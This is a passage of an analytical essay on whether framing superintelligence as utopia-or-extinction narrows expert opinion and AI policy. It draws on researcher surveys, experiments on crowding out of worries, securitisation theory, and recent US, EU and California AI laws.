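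A temporary stop to building superintelligence may still improve the chance of a good outcome. Suppose that building it today has a 50% chance of going well, and that in each year of a stop there is a 6% chance that researchers find a reliable way to make it safe and a 3% chance that somebody breaks the limit first. The researchers then succeed first two times out of three. If breaking the limit leads to the same 50% chance as before, the overall chance of success is about 83%. The stop is worth having even though it is certain to end, because if it fails, people face the same odds they would have faced without it.

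That last assumption may be too optimistic. Whoever breaks the limit is likely to be less careful than today's companies, and may have faster computers. If their chance of success is only 20%, the overall chance of success falls to 73%, which is still well above 50%. But if the annual chance that somebody breaks the limit also rises from 3% to 12%, the overall chance falls to about 47%, slightly worse than building straight away. The case for a temporary stop therefore depends on how quickly safety research advances, how well the limit holds, and who is most likely to break it.

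## Whether the framing narrows debate and policy in practice

Critics argue that people who see only salvation or ruin may never consider alternatives to building superintelligence or forgoing it, even if better ones exist. This criticism combines three claims: that experts believe in only two outcomes, that talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns, and that lawmakers consider fewer options as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, researchers might expect many different futures while the ministers they advise hear about only two.

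### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. The surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In one question, researchers divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from 2016.

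| Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (such as extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The figures add up to only 80% because each is the median for a single outcome, so perhaps nobody gave exactly this set of answers. But a median of 25% for "on balance good" means that at least half the researchers gave that outcome a chance of 25% or more. Those researchers cannot have believed that the only possible outcomes were extremely good or extremely bad.

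Averages would reveal less about what individual researchers believe. Suppose five researchers assign probabilities to five outcomes, from terrible to wonderful, and the average for each outcome is 20%. All five might have given every outcome 20%. Or two might have given the terrible and wonderful outcomes 50% each, while the other three were each certain of a different outcome in between. The averages are the same in both cases, although in the second, two of the five researchers fully accept the binary framing.

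Counting the people who think this way requires each person's complete answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers, and some of its results describe individuals. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

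Many researchers therefore take both extremes seriously, but they may also think outcomes in between are fairly likely. Two researchers could both count as optimists who see a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. One might give the remaining 95% to "extremely good" and so accept the binary framing. The other might give 20% to "extremely good" and 75% to the three outcomes in between.

The latest survey dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3% on average. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

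These answers don't show what researchers expect if the worst doesn't happen. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may think the other 90% is all utopia, or mostly a richer world with more fraud and fewer jobs. The question also groups extinction with permanent loss of power, as Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe does.

A defender of the binary framing could object that high-level machine intelligence isn't yet superintelligence, so the middling outcomes might belong to a temporary stage. The 2016 survey offers some evidence on this. The median researcher gave an 80% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, but only a 20% chance that it would do so within two years. Half of the respondents put the chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct at 40% or less. Many apparently expected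 AI to transform technology without expecting a jump so sudden that it would leave no time for partial successes. Their views may have changed since, because progress has been much faster than most people expected in 2016.

The sample may also miss the people most likely to accept the binary framing. In the latest round, AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Its researchers think the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

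Another study, using a different method, also found that experts take intermediate outcomes seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. In each round after the first, they saw how others had reasoned and could revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they rated severity on a scale from negligible to catastrophic and spread their probabilities across the middle and top of the scale. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if people carried on as usual.

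"Catastrophe" here means roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion would qualify, although humanity would recover from it. The study covers only five years, so it can't tell us what the experts think about the very long run, but it does show that they worry about large disasters that the binary framing leaves out.

### Two camps of experts

Experts can fall into two camps without believing that only two outcomes are possible. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a tool that people can control, while those in the second see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Someone in the first cluster might still expect AI to cause accidents, crime and unemployment.

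The experts in Field's survey were split partly over how much attention the danger deserves. Some 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to Bostrom's point that most goals give an AI reason to acquire resources. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps they found the subject unconvincing and so didn't learn its terms.

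Public debate about extinction looks more polarised than the survey responses do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to identify the conclusions about AI that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast stated between 2018 and March 2026, the premises behind them, and whether each speaker was optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. They also used the models to assess whether one person could consistently hold both an optimist's conclusion and a pessimist's.

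| Subject | Optimistic | Neutral | Pessimistic | Opposing pairs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 16 | 106 | 82% |
| Jobs | 66 | 18 | 36 | 37% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 33 | 29 | 26% |

About 8% of the conclusions about existential risk were neutral, compared with 34% of those about relationships. This fits the critics' complaint better than the surveys do. But podcast hosts have reason to invite people with strong opinions, and an "optimistic" conclusion can simply mean that a danger is manageable.

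The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the optimists, argues that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures along the way, such as personal AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages as a spam filter does. Such a world could still have plenty of manipulation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pessimists, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks such control would require enormously complex software to run for a hundred years or more without a single fatal bug.

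LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. The answers largely determine whether outcomes between success and ruin are possible. The future may contain many small disasters if failures come slowly and people can repair them, but not if the first serious failure is final.

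Most disagreement about existential risk follows this pattern. Koçak and colleagues looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. About two-thirds concerned forecasts or what causes what, 19% concerned present facts, and 11% concerned values. The 11% figure is less certain because speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer missing premises. Still, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they mainly disagreed about causes and forecasts.

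If that is right, evidence could in principle change people's minds about whether middling outcomes are likely, but it may take a long time, since the experts' views hardly converged in the earlier project. Koçak and colleagues also warn that people may start to treat their forecasts as part of their identity, and then new evidence would persuade fewer of them.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

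A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connection between them. The answer depends on whether concern about one reduces concern about the other.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argues that the framing does narrow debate and policy. He describes algorithms that direct warehouse workers' every movement, and content moderators who suffer psychological harm from watching videos of abuse so that AI systems can learn to recognise it. He thinks people overlook such suffering when they argue about hypothetical machines or, worse, may excuse it because a little harm today seems minor compared with saving humanity.

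Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in April 2025. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described harms it already causes, or stressed its benefits. Participants who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Participants in general were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

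This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But reading a few headlines is very different from hearing for years that AI may kill everyone. People might also stay worried about biased hiring software while doing less about it, for example by giving money to a different charity. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

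AI researchers have heard far more about extinction than most people, but it hasn't displaced their other concerns. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, around 70% of authoritarian control of populations and of worsening inequality, and only 46% of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

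These figures contradict the claim by some critics that extinction already dominates experts' concerns. They don't prove that talk of extinction has no effect, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have answered without it. Perhaps 95% would have been concerned about false information.

Crowding out is more plausible in institutions, which have limited staff and money. A voter can worry about both biased software and rogue AI, but an agency with 20 inspectors has to divide them between the two. O'Sullivan argues that wealthy donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, have steered researchers towards superintelligence. He adds that young academics go where the money and prestige are.

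To show that funding alignment research harms work on present problems, one would have to know where the money would have gone otherwise. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to alignment research. Work on present problems has lost $10 million if she would otherwise have paid for studies of biased software, but it has lost no money if her second choice was asteroid defence. It may still lose people, because a talented student who takes an alignment job can't also audit hiring software.

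*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction brings in investment and hype, which then distract people from current harms. Investment and fear of extinction did rise together after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made more people afraid. Even if fear did attract investors, that wouldn't mean anybody neglected current harms, since companies worry about scandals that damage their brands. This reply shows that critics haven't established the causal chain, but the chain could still be true, and some of the money may well have come from people who found the warnings exciting.

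### Emergency powers and trusted developers

Critics also expect the framing to change who makes decisions about AI. In O'Sullivan's account, the heads of AI companies warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity and then say they must build it before someone less careful does, which makes them seem indispensable. Consulting the public seems like a luxury if extinction is at stake, and pointless if superintelligence is inevitable. He concludes that a few companies end up with more money, less regulation and greater authority.

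O'Sullivan's main example raises a difficulty for his account. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour, and within days investors and employees forced it to take him back. O'Sullivan reads this as proof that companies drop their talk of saving humanity once it conflicts with profit. But if money settles the important disputes, the same companies might have gained the same power without any talk of extinction.

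The scholars Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry are more worried about governments. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) draws on the theory of securitisation, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. For example, a president might ban demonstrations after a bomb plot. It examines a proposal by the political scientist Nathan Sears to apply this way of thinking to the survival of humanity.

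They think it is dangerous to treat risks as threats. A man who has built a bomb is a threat, and the emergency ends when the police arrest him, but the risk that someone might build one never ends. A government that treats that risk as an emergency could keep its special powers forever and use them on people who have done nothing wrong. Like Cremer and Kemp, they cite Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as an example of where this can lead.

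Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. People disagree about what they want protected, and some are much more exposed to disaster than others. In practice the most powerful states would probably decide, and might present their own interests as everyone's. They warn that this could create a "global security elite" working within today's international hierarchy. Their article is about existential risk in general, mentions AI only in passing, and describes a danger rather than something they have observed.

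O'Sullivan fears that companies will escape regulation, whereas Hobson and Corry fear that governments will take too much power. Both could happen at once if a government gave a few favoured companies a protected monopoly. But the belief that misaligned AI would kill everyone doesn't by itself determine whom people trust, and it can also lead them to demand the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, call for a ban that would stop those companies from developing superintelligence.

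### What governments have done

O'Sullivan supports his case with three government measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks. The European Union's AI Act includes a section on "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

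He acknowledges that the executive order also covered civil rights, competition and labour, and that the AI Act regulates present harms, but he complains that political energy focuses on future systems. That may have been true of the executive order, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

California gives the clearest evidence against crowding out among lawmakers. In its 2025 session, the legislature passed one law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and another that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Both took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

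The European record looks better for the critics in some respects, because the AI Act bans some uses outright, such as most systems that infer workers' emotions, and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants. But the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Job applicants therefore have to wait for that protection, while the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones, since August 2026.

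But lawmakers postponed the duties because they wanted to reduce the burden on businesses and because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, so fear of superintelligence is a poor explanation for the delay. The same law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, both of which are present harms.

None of these laws gives a government emergency powers over AI. They mostly require companies to disclose information, report accidents, or avoid particular uses. So far, Hobson and Corry's fear hasn't come true in AI policy, although it might after a disaster.

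There is more evidence for O'Sullivan's worry about a few trusted companies. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press, so a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty under it. This leaves much of the checking to the companies. But Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, so he probably chose light rules more because of economic competition than fear of ruin.

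Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for an audit. They concluded that the company's AI development was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could have helped competitors, so readers can't judge how convincing that evidence was.

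State laws, agreements with the White House and proposals in Congress are starting to create requirements for independent audits, but for now METR depends on a company's permission for access. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that it can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. This concentration of knowledge is a problem even for people who think extinction is the most important risk, because without independent evidence they must take a company's word that its next model is safe.

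### Options nobody voted on

The laws show which options survived, but not which ones lawmakers never considered. Two parliaments could pass the same three AI laws, one after debating ten proposals and rejecting seven, the other after hearing of only three. Their statute books would be identical, although the second parliament had a much narrower debate.

O'Sullivan thinks several options deserve more attention. Governments or cooperatives could own important computing resources. Citizens' assemblies could decide whether a city's police may use facial recognition. Workers could control the data that their employers collect about them and help decide how algorithms manage their work. Some groups already do such things on a small scale. In Canada, the First Nations Information Governance Centre insists that data projects be accountable to the communities whose data they use, and unions have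 negotiated contract clauses about algorithmic management.

These experiments show that people can still think of alternatives, and carry some of them out, despite the talk of superintelligence. It is harder to tell whether that talk leads national lawmakers to ignore them. The law would omit publicly owned computing whether a minister rejected it because she was preoccupied with rogue AI, because it costs billions, or because companies lobbied against it.

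If the debate is narrow, surveys of researchers suggest that this doesn't reflect a consensus among experts. Asked in late 2024 what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose something faster than the current pace, 29% chose the current pace, and 34% chose something slower. About 72% wanted more AI safety research. These answers include several policies that don't depend on expecting either utopia or extinction.

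Researchers could test the claim about lawmakers by comparing early drafts of bills, responses to public consultations, and lists of witnesses from before and after 2023, when warnings of extinction became common. They would have to compare the number of witnesses from each group as well as its share of the total, because a group's share can fall without the group being crowded out. Suppose unions supplied 20 of the 50 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022 and 20 of the 200 in 2024. Their share would have fallen from 40% to 10%, but lawmakers would have heard from the same number of union witnesses in both years.
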